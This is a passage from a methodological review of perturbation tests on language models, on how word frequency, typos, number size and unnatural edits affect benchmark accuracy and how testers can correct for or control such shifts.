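| Common sense | 70.4% → 72.4% | 67.5% → 69.7% | 75.3% → 77.0% | not reported |
| Choosing a software tool | 61.4% → 64.0% | 60.5% → 66.7% | not reported | 63.2% → 66.7% |

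Models scored higher with common wording in every comparison. The tool results come from only about 114 items, so the gain for DeepSeek-V3 is three items. The arithmetic gains are larger, at about 60 problems for each of the first three models, and they appeared in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

This is better evidence than a correlation across prompts, because each pair contains two versions of the same question. Neither version is the original string, which also reduces the effect of memorisation. Some effect may remain, since GSM8K is written in plain language and the version with common wording is probably closer to the original.

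Selecting paraphrases by word frequency also selects for anything correlated with it. The arithmetic problems with rarer wording had a Flesch–Kincaid reading level of US school grade 6.4, compared with 4.4 for those with common wording, and their sentences were more deeply nested. To control for nesting, Lu and colleagues compared 144 pairs of translation sentences with equal depth. Common wording still scored 4.8 points higher on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. They did not report the same comparison for arithmetic, where the effect on accuracy was largest.

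The translation results are hard to interpret because BLEU compares each output with a translation of the original sentence, and a rare paraphrase often strays further from that sentence. In one example, "songs from the movie" became "tunes from the film" in the common version and "musical selections from the cinematic production" in the rare one. A faithful translation of the rare version would share fewer words with the reference and score lower. Common wording raised DeepSeek-V3's BLEU score in 99 of 100 languages, but this does not show that the model translated rare wording worse.

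Some paraphrases also changed the meaning, such as one that turned "child abuse or trauma" into "child exploitation or mental harm". If rare synonyms shift the meaning of arithmetic problems in the same way, some of the 8-point gap comes from altered questions.

Lu and colleagues report that whenever a model solved the rare version of an arithmetic problem, it also solved the common version. This is surprising because in most perturbation tests, some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as with the school science questions that Tran edited. With several hundred problems and three models, one would expect at least a few cases where a model solved only the rare version, so this result needs replication.

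### The mathematical argument for common wording

Lu and colleagues also try to prove that common wording is more predictable. They write a model's mean surprisal on a sentence as −ln sfreq(x) plus two corrections, one for the model's errors about overall word frequency and one for the effect of context. If B(x) is an upper limit on the size of the combined corrections for sentence x, then x is certain to have lower surprisal than its paraphrase x′ when

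ln[sfreq(x) / sfreq(x′)] > B(x) + B(x′)

Ordinary sentences are unlikely to meet this condition, because context has such a large effect. In the earlier ten-token SLOR example, context lowered mean surprisal by 4.0 nats in the original and 3.72 in the edit. The right-hand side is therefore at least 7.72, so the original's frequency score would have to be more than 2,000 times as high as the edit's. It is about 1.5 times as high. The original does have lower surprisal in that example, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

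Even a guarantee of lower surprisal would not prove that accuracy is higher. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two is a hypothesis supported by their experiments, not part of the proof.

### Rare words in fixed grammatical contrasts

White and Arase (2026) varied word frequency directly in *FreqBLiMP*, instead of choosing among paraphrases. They started from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a small difference makes one sentence ungrammatical, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". They kept BLiMP's 67 types of contrast and had a program fill in new nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands, with 1,000 pairs per contrast in each band.

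The bands use the Zipf scale, on which each point is a tenfold difference in frequency and 3 is about one occurrence per million words.

| Band | Zipf range | Occurrences per million words |
|---|---|---|
| Head (common) | 3.5 to 5.5 | about 3 to 320 |
| Tail (rare) | 2.4 to 3.2 | about 0.25 to 1.6 |
| XTail (very rare) | 1.2 to 2.2 | about 0.016 to 0.16 |

Three methods measure the models' preferences. The standard method checks whether the grammatical sentence has the higher probability. The second does the same after a lead-in stating that the next sentence is grammatically acceptable. The third asks the model whether each sentence is acceptable and checks which one gets the higher probability of "Yes".

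Rare words made the sentences much less probable. From the most to the least frequent words, the log probability per word fell by an average of 2.58, which makes each word about 13 times less probable if the logarithms are natural. Accuracy hardly changed. For the seven models without instruction training, it fell from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with very rare ones under the standard method. The average fall was 0.8 points with the lead-in. It was 2.8 points with the yes-or-no question, excluding one small model that was close to guessing.

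The results behind these averages differ greatly between contrasts. The next table gives the change in accuracy from common to very rare words, averaged over six models.

| What the contrast depends on | Standard method | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| The gender of the noun that "himself" or "herself" refers to, in a longer sentence | −9.9 | −17.9 |
| Whether a verb has a passive form | −14.1 | −15.1 |
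| Whether a verb can drop its object | −1.6 | −14.4 |
| Whether a verb can mean causing something to happen | −0.1 | −9.2 |
| The form of a question about the subject of a clause | +0.8 | +6.3 |
| Verb agreement despite another noun in a relative clause | +9.1 | +5.0 |

The contrasts on which models did worse depend on how a particular word is used. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that "flounce" does not usually take an object. It can judge subject-verb agreement from the word endings, even if both words are unfamiliar. For contrasts in word form, the median change was a rise of 0.4 points under both methods.

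Accuracy on some contrasts rose as the sentences became less probable, which the hypothesis does not predict. White and Arase suggest that rare words helped in some cases because common words can be misleading. For example, "the man bags" looks at first like a phrase about bags for men.

Three native speakers also judged 720 pairs from 12 of the contrasts. People got worse on the same contrasts where models had got worse. Their accuracy on the pairs they decided fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones, and they declined to decide on 32.5% of the very rare pairs, often because they did not know a word. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two people had judged as intended, the models' accuracy fell by 4.2 points instead of 6.7. Unclear items therefore account for part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

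The judges also rated naturalness from 1 to 5. On three contrasts where models had stayed accurate, the sentences scored only 2.15 with common words and 2.00 with very rare ones. The models chose correctly on 90.4% and 92.8% of these pairs, respectively. So models can be accurate on very unnatural sentences, at least on these three contrasts.

Rare words also appear in unusual combinations. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred there rose from 17.7% with common words to 86.3% with very rare ones. Within each contrast and frequency band, accuracy was only 2.2 points higher on the sentences with the most familiar combinations than on those with the least familiar.

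Because the program sets the frequency and keeps the contrast, this design gives the strongest evidence that rare words themselves have an effect. However, each band contains different sentences, so no item can be compared with its own original. The test may also understate the effect on ordinary benchmarks. Both sentences in a pair contain nearly the same rare words, so any general loss of probability largely cancels out when White and Arase compare them. It would not cancel out in an arithmetic problem, which has no second sentence.

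### Rewritten search queries

If low probability causes errors, rewriting a question in more predictable language should reduce them. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of rewriting in systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. GPT-4o wrote three of their perturbations, and van Nuenen's results suggest that rewriting by a large language model tends to lower perplexity, so the study is an indirect test of this prediction, though they did not design it as one.

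GPT-4o rewrote queries such as "when does the cannes film festival take place" to be more formal ("When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?"), vaguer ("When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?") or padded with unnecessary detail. The researchers also added typos to 10% or 25% of the words. They tested four search methods and three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on general and biomedical questions.

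The rewrites did not generally help. Vaguer wording lowered the language models' accuracy on every dataset, whether they answered from memory or received the correct documents. Unnecessary detail made little difference on general questions but caused large drops on biomedical ones, although it sometimes helped Llama 3.1 8B answer from memory. Formal wording affected the search methods least, and it helped or hurt the language models depending on the model and dataset.

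Vaguer wording is weak evidence against the hypothesis because it can remove information. GPT-4o sometimes replaced "rapper" with "artist", which makes a question harder to answer however predictable the new wording is. The formal rewrites are the fairest comparison because they change little besides style. Their results were mixed, which suggests that a more polished question is not reliably easier for a model.

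A rewritten query can also make the search worse. On general questions from Google users, with one of the search methods and Llama 3.1 8B, changes in the whole system's accuracy had correlations of 0.27 to 0.40 with changes in search quality, and at most 0.16 with changes in the language model's own accuracy. On the biomedical questions, the pattern was reversed. A drop in such a system's accuracy is therefore not evidence about how a language model handles improbable text unless the tester measures the search and the language model separately, as Perçin and colleagues did.

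Typos had a different effect from the rewrites. They lowered accuracy sharply when the language models answered from memory, but at the 10% level the models mostly recovered when given the correct documents, even though the query was just as improbable. The documents probably helped by showing the correct spelling of the important words and supplying the facts, which suggests that the typos lowered accuracy by hiding information.

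### Typos and filler

Misspellings and filler words both make a question less like ordinary written text. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four benchmarks, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They altered 10% of the words with neighbouring-key typos or swapped letters, or inserted filler such as "um" and "you know" at the same rate.

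On average across all models and benchmarks, neighbouring-key typos lowered accuracy by 13.0 points and swapped letters by 15.6, while filler lowered it by only 0.2. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the original problems, 84.0% with filler, 70.6% with neighbouring-key typos and 56.9% with swapped letters. Larger models lost accuracy too. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 9.3 points to neighbouring-key typos with its reasoning mode off and 14.7 with it on.

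Romanou and colleagues found a much smaller loss for Claude Opus 4.5 on MMLU, despite a far higher typo rate. The models and benchmarks differ, so neither result is a general estimate of how much typos lower current models' scores.

Some of the GSM8K errors may also come from invalid edits. Zhu and colleagues report that numbers are the main factor in failures on that benchmark. Swapping the digits of 16, for example, would change the correct answer.

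Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the way typos break words into unusual tokens. To rule out length as the cause, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's performance on versions of 500 GSM8K problems with nearly equal numbers of tokens.

| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4% |
| Filler | 63 | 68.6% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
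| Neighbouring-key typos | 62 | 64.2% |

This comparison supports their explanation only weakly. The model scored 2 points lower with neighbouring-key typos than with padding, a difference of ten problems, but 2 points higher with swapped letters. The losses are also far smaller than in the main experiment, where the same model, benchmark and typo rate gave drops of 18 points for neighbouring keys and 28 for swapped letters. Their regression on 4,160 examples is better evidence. It linked broken words to a higher chance that a correct answer became wrong, and the link grew stronger when they controlled for the change in length.

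They also tried to reverse the damage inside the models. In one experiment on 100 problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% on the originals and 42% with typos. Replacing the internal representations of broken words with those of similar intact words raised the score to 52%. In another experiment, they restored both the original words' representations and the original attention pattern, which controls how much each token draws on the others. This recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four models. Restoring attention alone made those three models do worse on average.

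These repairs suggest that typos make words harder for the model to recognize. That would reduce accuracy even if the model handled all correctly spelled text equally well, and it would explain why the correct documents helped in the search experiment. Filler leaves every original word intact, so it does not cause this problem.

The filler result may also count against the hypothesis, depending on how surprising the filler was. The control matched the versions by number of tokens, but they could still differ in probability. An "um" in the middle of an exam question might add as much surprisal as a misspelled word. If so, improbability alone cannot explain the drop, because two equally improbable edits had very different effects. But if the filler was much more predictable than the typos, we would expect it to be harmless under the hypothesis.

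## Correcting a measured drop for the shift

After running a perturbation test, a tester can try to estimate how much of the drop comes from the shift in the text. If the edits changed a measurable feature, the tester can include that feature in a statistical model of the results. The tester can also discard the unnatural edits and recalculate the drop, or correct the tested model's scores for a preference that the unnatural text produced.

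### Adding number size to a regression

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. Each template marked the names and numbers that could vary, gave each number a range, and added conditions such as divisibility to keep the answers whole numbers. A program then generated 50 variants of each problem, making 50 test sets that need the same reasoning steps.

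Scores still varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B. On the original problems, 21 of the 25 models scored above the centre of their spread, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesise that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

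They had chosen number ranges close to those in GSM8K, so that the benchmark would test reasoning more than arithmetic. But the variants contain larger integers than the originals, as Długosz and colleagues showed, so harder arithmetic could explain some of the drop. To estimate how much, they gave each problem a digit load:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum covers every whole number written in digits, but not fractions or number words such as "three". Each extra digit adds about 1 to γ. "12 apples at $3 each" has a γ of 1.08 + 0.48 = 1.56, and "463 apples at $57 each" has a γ of 2.67 + 1.76, or about 4.42.

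They then fitted two mixed models to each language model's results. The first estimates the drop without regard to number size:

log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × V + u

P is the probability that the language model solves the problem, and V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term u is specific to each template, which allows some problems to be harder than others in every version. The second model adds number size, where γ_c is γ minus its average over all the problems:

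log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × V + c × γ_c + u

In the first model, e^b is an odds ratio, the odds of solving a variant divided by the odds of solving its original. In the second, it is the odds ratio between a variant and an original with the same digit load.

Microsoft's phi-2, a small model from 2023, solved 60.0% of the originals and 39.7% of the variants. Its odds of solving a problem fell from 1.5 to 0.66, a ratio of 0.44. The first mixed model gives a lower ratio, 0.23, because it compares versions of the same problem, whereas the overall figures include many problems so easy or so hard for phi-2 that new numbers make little difference.

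In the second model, each one-unit increase in γ multiplies phi-2's odds of success by 0.76. Changing 12 apples at $3 to 463 apples at $57 would multiply the odds by about 0.46, lowering a 60% chance of success to 41%.

To test whether b differs from zero, Długosz and colleagues redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and refitted the model each time. The p-value is twice the share of estimates of b on the less common side of zero. Redrawing whole templates keeps all the variants of a problem together, because 50 variants of one problem are not independent evidence.

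Of the 20 models tested, 8 showed a significant change (p < 0.05). The next table shows the results for those eight after the adjustment for number size.

| Model | Originals solved | Variants solved | Odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.013 | 0.239 |
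| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.043 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.025 | 0.207 |

Adjusting for number size removed statistical significance for four of the eight models, but that count is a poor measure of how much of the effect number size explains. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the adjustment removed about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, 40% for Mistral, about a fifth for phi-2, gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, and little or nothing for the other three. Phi-2 and gemma-2b lost about the same share of their effect, but only gemma-2b lost significance, because its p-value was already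 close to 0.05.

### What the regression leaves out

Długosz and colleagues also asked the eight models to write Python functions, so that an interpreter did the arithmetic. Number size then had no significant effect on any model. With the simpler of the two code prompts, phi-2 solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, so its 20-point drop disappeared.

In the regression, number size accounted for only about a fifth of phi-2's effect, so γ probably misses much of what makes arithmetic hard. It does not measure fractions, decimals, carrying or the size of intermediate results, and adjusting for it can remove only the effects it captures.

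Asking for code also changes the prompt, and that change alone could remove a drop. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the alternative prompts, including two that left the arithmetic to the model. But phi-2 still dropped 8 and 17 points with those two prompts, so arithmetic is the more likely explanation for its drop.

### How firm the count of eight is

Twenty tests will produce about one significant result by chance even if nothing has changed. When Długosz and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for this, only phi-2's drop remained significant.

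However, a real effect can still produce a non-significant result. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points, slightly more than Mathstral, but its p-value was 0.078. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.21 to 1.07, so the data are consistent with both no change and a nearly fivefold fall in the odds. Intervals this wide are unsurprising with only 100 original problems.

Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change was a loss of 5.3 points. These drops are weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than their variants, all the models would tend to do worse on the variants.

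The new drops also differ from the published ones, by as much as 24 points for gemma-7b. Some of these differences may come from clerical errors. In the comparison table, gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version have the same published score on the variants, 25.6%, and four other pairs of models also share a score.

All 20 models have open weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models, with 31 to 120 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems whose numbers they had changed but kept small. Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 points, and large numbers cannot explain these drops.

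However, Barker and colleagues edited only problems that the source model had already solved, which exaggerates the drop. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would score 100% on the selected originals and about 90% on a second attempt at the same problems. This selection effect probably does not explain a 26-point drop, but it could explain much of a 12-point one. Invalid edits could also contribute, although the researchers recalculated each answer and audited the edited problems. On two collections of shorter, more regular problems, most scores stayed near or above 98%.

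### Keeping only the natural edits

A program-repair tool proposes fixes for faulty code. To test its robustness, researchers edit the code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable, and check whether the tool can still repair it. Some of these edits produce code that no programmer would write. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked developers to identify such edits.

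They began by interviewing four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant for an edit to code. From the interviews, they derived two criteria. An edit is unnatural if it makes the original code harder to read or breaks its coding conventions. Both criteria compare the edited code with the original, so any difficulty that was already there does not count against the edit.

The researchers then applied 18 kinds of edit to 220 real bugs in Java programs, which gave 1,098 edited versions. They ran each program's tests to check that it still behaved the same way, a stricter check on validity than most edits to ordinary text receive. Ten other developers judged the edits on a four-point scale from "disagree" to "agree", with five developers judging each edit. A developer's judgement counted as "unnatural" if they agreed, even weakly, that the edit met either criterion.

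The developers found 58.8% of the edits natural and 19.3% unnatural, and the rest fell into neither group. Edits to whole statements, such as turning one kind of loop into another, were unnatural most often, at 62.4%.

Only 52.4% of the edited programs that exposed a weakness in a tool came from natural edits. Le-Cong and colleagues conclude that unnatural edits significantly affect the findings of robustness tests. But natural edits made up only 58.8% of all edits. If both percentages refer to the same pool of edits, the other edits exposed a weakness only about 1.3 times as often as natural ones. Discarding the other edits would remove nearly half of the failures, mainly because it would remove 41% of the tests.

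A filter that removes edits can make a tool look more robust just by giving it fewer chances to fail. Suppose each edit has a 10% chance of causing a failure, and a bug counts as a failure if any of its edits causes one. With five edits per bug, 41% of bugs would fail. If the filter left three, 27% would fail, even though the remaining edits are no easier. Reporting the failure rate per edit avoids this problem.

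Filtering out unnatural edits also changes which kinds of edit the test contains. Of the 1,098 edits, 854 changed variable names and only 140 changed whole statements. Filtering discards most of the statement edits, so the filtered result mainly measures robustness to renaming.

The two criteria also do not measure how common an edit is. Replacing a variable's name with its first letter may make code harder to read, but programmers often use one-letter names. A tester who wants to know how a tool will perform on real code might keep such an edit even if developers dislike it.

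Across seven repair tools, the natural edits alone changed the outcome for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs. Some changes were improvements, but overall performance fell significantly, so unnatural code cannot fully explain the tools' brittleness.

### An automatic score for natural code

Judging the 1,098 edits took about 60 hours of work and cost around US$800. To make filtering cheaper, Le-Cong and colleagues developed an automatic score based on cross-entropy, which is the mean surprisal per token. They tried several reference models, from simple word-sequence counts to Code Llama, a language model for code.

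The cross-entropy of the edited code alone was misleading, because it depended strongly on how predictable the original had been. Their score, called Relative Naturalness Changes, therefore measures the relative change between the two versions. In its simplest form, a relative change in cross-entropy (CE) is

[CE(edited) − CE(original)] / CE(original)

An edit that raises cross-entropy from 1.0 to 1.2 nats scores 0.2, and one that raises it from 2.0 to 2.2 scores 0.1. The same absolute change gets a higher score when the original code was more predictable.

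The score separated natural from unnatural edits with an AUC of 0.7, which is better than chance but too weak for a reliable filter. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that keeps 90% of the natural edits also keeps about 70% of the unnatural ones. Among the edits that the developers clearly classified, this cut-off would reduce the unnatural share only from 25% to about 20%. A tester could use the score to choose which edits people should check first, but people would still need to judge them.

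### Correcting a preference for one answer

Odd text can also lower accuracy by making a model favour one answer, as GPT-4o did when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from MNLI. Their correction, called centred accuracy, takes each answer's score on an item, subtracts that answer's average score over all the edited items, and then chooses the answer with the highest result. This adjustment does not use the correct answers.

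The next table shows a made-up example with four yes-or-no questions. Each number is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", so the model answers "yes" when the number is positive.

| Correct answer | Original | After the edit | After recentring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2.0 | +3.0 | +1.6 |
| No | −2.0 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Yes | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| No | −1.0 | +1.1 | −0.3 |

The model answers all four original questions correctly. After the edit, it always answers "yes" and gets two right. The average lead for "yes" is then 1.4, and subtracting this average raises the number of correct answers to three. Half of the drop therefore came from a preference for "yes" and half from a loss of information about the third question.

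Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that the correction helped much more in some cases than in others. The next table gives six of their results for deleted nouns. RTE and ANLI are entailment benchmarks like MNLI. For ANLI, annotators wrote second sentences intended to mislead strong models.

| Model and benchmark | Share given the most frequent answer | Drop in accuracy | Drop after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|
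| Qwen3.8-27B, RTE | 51% → 90% | 35.7 | 25.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, RTE | 64% → 99% | 32.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MNLI | 35% → 57% | 25.9 | 20.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, ANLI (first round) | 56% → 97% | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ANLI (first round) | 39% → 59% | 32.3 | 32.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, RTE | 62% → 60% | 21.7 | 23.5 |

The largest recovery from recentring was about 10 points, for Qwen3.8-27B on RTE. But a strong preference for one answer does not guarantee a large recovery. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 97% of the ANLI items, yet recentring recovered less than 2 points, so its scores contained little information about the right answer.

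The correction can also change how robust a model looks. To compare models that start from different scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (edited score − chance) / (original score − chance)

On MNLI, chance is one in three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy but 49% by centred accuracy.

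Recentring works best when the correct answers are fairly balanced. If 90% of them are "yes", a high average score for "yes" is mostly justified, and subtracting it would make the model answer "no" too often. For a set of biomedical questions on which the models answered "yes" by default, the researchers used AUC instead, because it does not depend on a cut-off between the answers. Both methods need the model's answer scores, which some commercial models do not provide.

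A paper should report both the raw and the corrected drop. The raw drop measures how much worse the model's answers have become, which matters because users do not normally get recentred answers. The corrected drop measures how much information about the answer the model has lost. Deleting every noun is an extreme edit, so milder perturbations may cause a weaker preference and leave less to correct.

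### When adjustment gives the wrong answer

A tester could replace γ with each item's surprisal in a regression and interpret the remaining effect of the perturbation as the part that oddness does not explain. Oddness is a mediator, meaning that it results from the edit and may in turn affect accuracy, so adjusting for it biases the result if an unmeasured factor influences both oddness and accuracy.

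Suppose a benchmark has 100 items in plain language and 100 in technical language. The model solves 90% of the plain originals and 60% of the technical ones. The perturbation lowers both figures by 10 percentage points, and oddness itself has no effect on accuracy. Before the perturbation, 10 plain items and 50 technical items are odd. Afterwards, 50 plain items and 90 technical items are odd. The tester records which texts are odd but not which are technical.

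| | Originals solved | Perturbed items solved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 79.3% of 140 | 75.0% of 60 | 4.3 |
| Odd text | 65.0% of 60 | 60.7% of 140 | 4.3 |
| All items | 75.0% of 200 | 65.0% of 200 | 10.0 |

Comparing texts that are equally odd gives a drop of only 4.3 points. The tester would conclude that oddness caused the other 5.7 points, although it caused none of the drop.

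The error arises because the edit makes many plain items odd. Of the 60 originals that are odd, 50 (83%) are technical. Of the 140 perturbed items that are odd, 90 (64%) are technical. The comparison is therefore between harder originals and easier perturbed items, which hides part of the drop. The same thing happens among the natural texts, where the technical share falls from 36% to 17%.

If the tester also records which items are technical, the error disappears, because every group then shows a drop of 10 points. Comparing each perturbed item with its own original also removes the error, even if the tester doesn't know what makes some items harder. The template term in Długosz and colleagues' regression helps in a similar way, because with 51 versions of each problem, most of the evidence about number size comes from comparing versions of the same problem.

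Pairing does not help when the unmeasured cause lies in the edit. A synonym in the wrong sense, such as "odoriferous" for "sweet", makes a review odder and also changes its meaning. If the change of meaning causes the error, the regression will still attribute it to oddness. Oddness may also look harmless when it is not, because an odd edit can make the text clearer. For example, replacing every "she" in an arithmetic problem with "Maria" sounds strange but clarifies who has the apples. Comparing the perturbation with an equally odd control edit reduces this problem.

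Filtering carries the same risk, since keeping only the natural edits means using only one row of the table. In this example, the model solves 75% of the 60 perturbed items that remain natural. A tester who compares this with the 75% for all 200 originals would find no drop. But 50 of those 60 items are plain, and the model solved 85% of the 60 in their original form. Comparing the same items before and after the edit therefore shows the full 10-point drop.

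## Designs that keep naturalness equal

A statistical correction can adjust only for features the tester has measured. A tester can avoid part of this problem by comparing sets of texts that are about equally natural and differ mainly in the factor under test. The usual method is to pair each perturbation with a control edit of similar size or naturalness, then check whether the perturbation changes the model's answers more than the control does.

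### Paraphrases of the same size

Yang and colleagues match the control edit to the perturbation in size. They measure size as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the perturbed version, divided by the number of tokens in the original. In a 58-token message about arm pain, swapping the patient's gender changes one token, or 1.7%.

They then ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original so that the meaning stays the same and the same share of tokens changes. A program measures the share changed in each attempt and reports it to GPT-5.2, for up to 50 attempts. They accept an attempt as a match if it is within half a percentage point of the target. If none is, they use the closest attempt that does not exceed the target. For the arm-pain message, GPT-5.2 changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache", which also changes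 one token.

Finally, they run the model on all three versions and compare the two effects for each item:

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

Here pᵢ is the original, pᵢ′ the perturbed version and pᵢ″ the paraphrase, and d measures how far the model's answer probabilities move between two versions. A t-test checks whether the average Δ is above zero. For the *flip rate*, the share of items on which the answer changes, they resample the items at random many times and count how often the perturbation's rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

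The medical exam result mentioned at the start came from the smaller of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its output.

| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The smaller model's result does not rule out an effect of gender. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with an excess over paraphrasing of up to about 3.4 points. The larger model's excess of 1.4 points is well inside that range.

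### Retesting a medical benchmark

Yang and colleagues also retested MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 patient cases. An earlier analysis had concluded that changes in gender and style affected language models more than they did human experts. For each case, the model answers yes or no to whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as lab tests. The perturbations swap or remove the patient's gender, add uncertain phrases such as "I think", or add colourful language such as "really" and exclamations.

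Using two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change brought the total to 120 tests, of which only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All 5 significant results concerned the effect of colourful language on the 8-billion-parameter model.

The count of 120 overstates the evidence because the five measures describe the same answers. There are only 24 combinations of perturbation, question and model, and 2 of them gave a significant result. Three of the measures register only changed answers and rarely detected moderate effects in the researchers' simulations. The smaller model also answered "yes" to the question about resources in 99% of the original cases, which left almost no room for a perturbation to increase that share.

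As a positive check on the method, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%, which is 84 and 96 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative check, they asked the same question but raised the patient's age by one year instead. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046).

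The method therefore detects a very large effect and mostly does not flag a trivial one, but neither check shows that it would detect a small effect in 100 cases. A larger test suggests that it can detect small effects with enough data. On 4,472 short biographies, swapping gender changed Qwen3-32B's choice between "professor" and "nurse" only 0.7 points more often than paraphrasing did, and the difference was significant.

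### Why the size of the control matters

Yang and colleagues tested whether matching on size was necessary by paraphrasing the MedPerturb cases at five sizes, from 5% to 60% of tokens. Across these sizes, the smaller model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on the question about managing at home and from 5% to 13% on the question about visiting a clinic. A control can therefore hide a real effect if it is too large or create a false one if it is too small.

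As a simpler control, they also put the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before each case. On the question about managing at home, colourful language flipped the larger model's answer 10 points more often than this sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a matched paraphrase. For the smaller model, the corresponding differences were 26 and 17 points.

The paraphrases matched small edits well but were often too small to match large ones. When the perturbation changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a point of the target, and the others fell short by an average of 27 points. For example, matching the colourful version of the arm-pain message required 222 token changes, but the best paraphrase made 142. A perturbation should exceed a smaller control more easily, so these shortfalls could inflate the effect of colourful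 language, though half of its paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target. For the same reason, the shortfalls strengthen the findings of no effect.

A tester could also use the unedited prompt as the control, running it repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the perturbation changed the answers more than this random variation did. It also changed them more than the paraphrase did in only 2 of those 14. The two tests use different statistics, so the comparison does not show exactly how much general sensitivity to wording contributes, but it does show that random variation alone is too weak a control.

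### What equal size leaves unequal

Two edits that change the same share of tokens can still differ in perplexity and fluency. If a synonym program produces the perturbation and GPT-5.2 writes a fluent paraphrase that changes just as large a share, the difference between their effects still includes the effect of odd wording.

A paraphrase can also change the meaning. In a medical case, a small change in wording may make a symptom sound worse or the patient sound less reliable, which may give the model a good reason to change its answer. This makes the control's effect too large, so the test becomes conservative because the perturbation needs a larger effect to exceed the control's.

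The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose a perturbation turns 14 of 100 answers from right to wrong, while a paraphrase turns 7 from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. Both have a flip rate of 14%, but the perturbation lowers accuracy by 14 points and the paraphrase leaves it unchanged. A tester who wants to explain a drop in accuracy should therefore compare the changes in accuracy as well as the flip rates.

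The same problem limits another of Yang and colleagues' results. In a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 changes of gender, race or age had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. But these tests compared how far the answers moved, regardless of direction, so they could miss a consistent shift if paraphrases moved answers just as far, some toward "yes" and some toward "no".

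### Matching on surprisal

Yang and colleagues suggest comparing a perturbation with a distribution of acceptable small edits. Matching those edits to the perturbation on surprisal as well as size would bring them closer to equal naturalness. The steps below are a proposal and don't describe a published study.

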